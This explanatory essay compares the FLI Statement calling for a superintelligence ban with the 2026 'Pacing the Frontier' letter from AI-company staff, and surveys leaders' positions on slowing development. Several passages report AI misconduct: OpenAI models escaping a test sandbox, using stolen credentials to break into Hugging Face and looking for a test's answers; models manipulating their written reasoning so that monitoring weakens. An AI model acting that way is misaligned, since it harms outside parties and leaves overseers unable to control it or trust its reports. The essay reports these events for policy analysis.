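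Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and then work out specific plans. He also asked why even the version Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which he said people rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of superintelligence.

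Ball is right that enforcement would be harder, because an inspector can see a child working in a factory, but a government could hide a training run in a data centre. However, Tegmark argued that people can call for a law before they have drafted it, and Ball's answer does not affect that.

A ban also risks creating unchecked power, but the risk depends on how governments enforce it. One participant in the exchange pointed out that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. An international ban would probably still give somebody intrusive powers of inspection, and nobody who replied explained how to limit those powers.

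Ball added that the US would lose a lot by slowing down while other countries did not. Tegmark thinks this confuses two races. He argues that the US can compete for economic and military dominance with AI tools it can control, while a race to build uncontrollable superintelligence is a "suicide race" that China's leaders don't want to win. Part of his evidence was second-hand. He said Musk had told Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China in place of the Communist Party, and that China issued its first AI regulations within a month. This is suggestive at best, since governments can regulate AI for many reasons.

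Much of the disagreement is about how likely disaster is. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation at over 90%. At Ball's odds, almost any restrictive global regime would be worse than the risk. This makes his argument awkward for the company leaders to use. Dario Amodei, whose own estimate is 25%, would need a much stronger reason to think a ban was worse.

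Krishnan called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. This is the weakest of the objections, because the proposed ban would not cover other AI tools. Mowshowitz noted that Krishnan did not expect even AGI soon. If Krishnan was right about that, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development for years.

Ball had a better version of the same worry. He thought a law would have to define superintelligence and might ban useful systems by accident. His example was an AI that had largely solved mathematics, beat everyone at coding and legal reasoning, and sped up AI research. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would be dangerous.

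Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could instead list the harms society won't accept and make companies show that their systems won't cause them, much as drug companies must for their drugs. He wanted to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the US government. Ball thought a regulator for something as general as AI would soon take on other concerns, and might block a beneficial model because it would eliminate jobs. But he conceded that lawsuits, his preferred remedy for most harms, work badly when the damage exceeds what a company could pay.

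Tegmark's proposal avoids the problem of definition, but it is a licensing system rather than the prohibition in the Statement. Ball pointed out at the end of the debate that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself. Tegmark was also inconsistent about when the restriction should apply. He said that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence before it can be controlled, but his one light requirement would apply only "before we launch it", which is closer to OpenAI's position than to his own institute's.

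Ball's remaining objection was to the word "until". He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he could not see how existing research could continue under a ban that ended once someone had proved superintelligence safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed. He had assumed FLI added the conditions as a compromise to make the Statement more appealing to people like Ball.

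Ball's phrase "until proven safe" is stricter than the statement's wording, which requires broad scientific consensus. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos mocked the conditions by calling for a ban on supercolliders until scientists agreed that the machines would not create a black hole that swallowed the universe. In *AI 140 trying to hold the line*, Mowshowitz replied that scientists did reach that consensus first, and that Congress had to agree as well. This is a good reply, but AI researchers may not be able to settle the question before building the system, as physicists could before switching on the collider.

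This is why the research objection is the strongest. The Statement allows work on weaker systems, and researchers can learn a lot from them, but a method that controls a weaker system may fail on one that can outthink the people testing it. If so, scientists might never reach a consensus without building something close to what the Statement prohibits. This is also a problem for OpenAI's plan, because a company that has to build superintelligence to find out whether it can control it takes the risk before it knows.

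## The position in between: staff and leaders who want the power to slow down

Someone can reject the Statement and still want governments to be able to slow AI development. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked for governments to have that ability. By September, several leaders who had not signed the Statement were calling for a slower pace.

### What staff argued in 2025

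Staff had been arguing about this since before the Statement came out. In autumn 2025, researchers from several AI companies debated on LessWrong whether the companies' safety researchers should publicly back a ban on AGI or superintelligence. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the Statement, thought it was really bad to race towards superintelligence before anyone knew how to stop it killing everyone, and he wished people could coordinate to avoid doing so.

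One OpenAI employee opposed any ban on AGI, partly because a ban would deprive people of AGI's benefits, but would happily have banned "dangerous" superintelligence in advance. An Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable was about 70% confident that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the status quo. This person still saw little point in campaigning for one in 2025 without a frightening accident or much more public support.

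A safety researcher at Google DeepMind argued against speaking out on practical grounds. The researcher thought that a ban was politically out of reach, that governments would probably implement it badly, and that staff who embarrassed their employer in public could lose influence inside the company. The researcher would also have been shocked if more than 50 company employees, out of thousands, had publicly asked for everything to be shut down. The other side replied that policymakers take the staff's silence to mean that things are under control, and that even a dozen respected people at one company could make it easier for others to speak.

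The thread involved a few people on a forum whose readers worry about AI more than most people do, so we can't tell from it how common each view was. But it shows how a researcher could share the fear behind the Statement and still not sign.

### Pacing the Frontier

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing frontier AI development.

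The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement does not describe the tools. Experts cited by Nolan say the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules. Without that, a company that slowed down would have to take its rivals' word that they had too.

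A security breach had just made the request seem more urgent. Two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and look for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face caught the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

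On the day the list was published, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy titled *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. The list then had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

The signatories are still a small minority of the staff. Dividing slightly later counts by staff numbers from LinkedIn gives about 10% of Anthropic, 3% of OpenAI and 2% of Google DeepMind, according to a calculation quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some Google signatories work elsewhere in the company, such as in its cloud business. Senior people were more likely to sign than these percentages suggest. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

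Amodei signed the petition, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Altman, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk are not among the 867 named signatories, but Altman was clearly in favour. The day after publication he told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the petition as companies.

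### Why so many more signed

FLI had counted only fifteen current employees among the Statement's signatories. There are at least four possible reasons why *Pacing the Frontier* got so many more:

- It asks for much less. A signatory could believe that nobody will ever need to slow down.
- The situation had changed. AI was doing more of the companies' research, and the Hugging Face breach had alarmed people.
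- Signing carried less risk, because two of the employers endorsed the statement and several executives had signed it.
- Staff could sign anonymously, and 267 of the first 1,134 did.

Signatories' comments suggest that the milder request mattered a lot. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme". She wrote that it might never be necessary, but that nobody could safely invent it during a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Another OpenAI employee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, opposed stopping and said this was the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable. It's hard to imagine any of these three signing a call for prohibition.

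Signatories' comments also suggest that the situation had changed. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, wrote that the recent pace had shocked even him. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish it was easier to find big improvements in training, and now "kind of" wished it was harder. Some signatories wanted to go much further than the text. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development".

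My guess is that the milder wording explains more of the increase than the breach does, because so many of the comments are about having an option rather than using it.

Dean Ball also signed. Since calling the Statement silly in 2025, he had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one "would be negligent". He thought an agreement could start with just the US and China. His earlier objections were mostly to a global body with unchecked power, so this doesn't contradict them. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed because he shared that worry. He thought people who invented a coordination mechanism during a crisis would be sure to end up with a bad one.

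Nate Soares thought the statement was too soft. He pointed out that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation, and that someone would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this way about its safety. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement understates the danger but thought it was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatories. Both can be right, because the soft wording made an impressive list of signatories possible but also means we can't tell from the list how many of them would support a real slowdown.

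### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI had asked for something similar seven weeks earlier. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organisation that could help the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". In the same plan, they kept the automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals.

Three months later, Pachocki (2026) was more worried. In *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI checks its models largely by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. He was worried partly because this check was becoming less reliable, since newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating what they do write. He hoped that voluntary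 slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

Pachocki also explained why OpenAI keeps going. He believes that automating AI research is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he stressed that this did not make speeding up the right choice for researchers as a whole. A choice that is sensible for OpenAI may therefore be bad for everyone, and the supporters make the same argument for a rule that binds all the companies.

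Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, thought the essay was circular, because Pachocki's best argument for training smarter models quickly was that people will need them as a defence against other AI. Pachocki could consistently want both defensive systems and slower frontier development, though the two aims are in tension. But a company could use the need for defence to justify almost any new model, and Pachocki warned against letting it become an excuse for recklessness.

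On 9 September, OpenAI adopted some of this as policy. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Lehane also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

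Lehane's sentence sounds a lot like the Statement, which also has an "until", but it is less restrictive. It covers only "fully autonomous" self-improvement. OpenAI still plans to build automated researchers that work under human supervision, and that process might also end in superintelligence. Lehane's sentence also doesn't require scientific consensus or public support. Unless Congress sets a standard, OpenAI will decide for itself what counts as safe.

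### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei went further than asking for tools, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group could take over the whole internet.

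His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

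The first step makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow anything by itself. The second step introduces the limits, and it depends on other companies. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that progress would still seem fast. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei also thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

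Amodei's essay also bears on whether researchers can learn enough about safety without building superintelligence. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about alignment from models that weak. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he described current models as an almost endless gold mine, and thought an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, researchers can do a lot of useful work before they need anything close to superintelligence. That weakens the strongest objection to the Statement, although it doesn't show that this work would ever be enough.

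The other leaders responded within hours. Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown that year, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz pointed out that the leaders had not yet agreed on what "slow" means. David Sacks, who had by then left the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their support for a slowdown was just another attempt to use regulation for their own benefit.

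Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down, Anthropic might well keep its lead. That is a good reason not to let Amodei set the terms of a slowdown, even if he is right about the danger.

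Voluntary promises also may not last. In July 2026, FLI's reviewers found that four companies had weakened earlier commitments to pause. A company that can rewrite its own commitment is most likely to do so when the commitment becomes hard to keep, which is when it matters.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

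He was arguing against a halt to AI development in general, while the Statement would allow most of it to continue, so he was not quite rejecting the Statement's proposal. If automated research is the most likely route to superintelligence, his speed limits might even accomplish part of what the prohibition is meant to do. But his reasons for rejecting a pause, especially the one about authoritarian states, would also apply to a ban on superintelligence.

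Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked much of the proposed law but not the strategy behind it. Amodei hopes Anthropic's good practices will push its rivals to copy them. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic can only set this example by also racing to superintelligence, which makes its rivals race too. He added that even its best practices are "still woefully inadequate".

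### The two statements compared

| | The Statement | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What would it restrain? | Development of superintelligence | Nothing for now. Governments could later use the tools to slow automated AI development |
| When? | From the start, until both conditions hold | Only if slowing down becomes necessary |
| Who decides? | Scientists and the public decide when the prohibition ends, but it names no enforcer | It doesn't specify. The US government would support an international effort to build the tools |
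| What if nobody agrees? | Once in force, the prohibition stays | Development continues |

Automated AI research is probably easier to regulate than superintelligence, because it is already happening and companies can measure it. Kahn reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked. A regulator could ask for numbers like that, but nobody can measure how close a training run is to superintelligence. But the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* haven't settled on a definition either. Lauren Deason, who signed at Meta, wrote that the idea of pacing needed "much more clarity".

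A ban on superintelligence would need most of the same tools, since governments would have to check what was happening in one another's data centres. Someone who wants a ban therefore has good reason to sign both, as Gao did, while someone like Ball can sign only the second.

The Statement and *Pacing the Frontier* differ most in what happens when people disagree about whether a system is safe. Suppose half the experts think the next system is safe and the other half think it could kill everyone. The Statement's prohibition would bar any company from building it, while under a system with only the tools *Pacing the Frontier* asks for, companies could go ahead unless governments agreed to use those tools.
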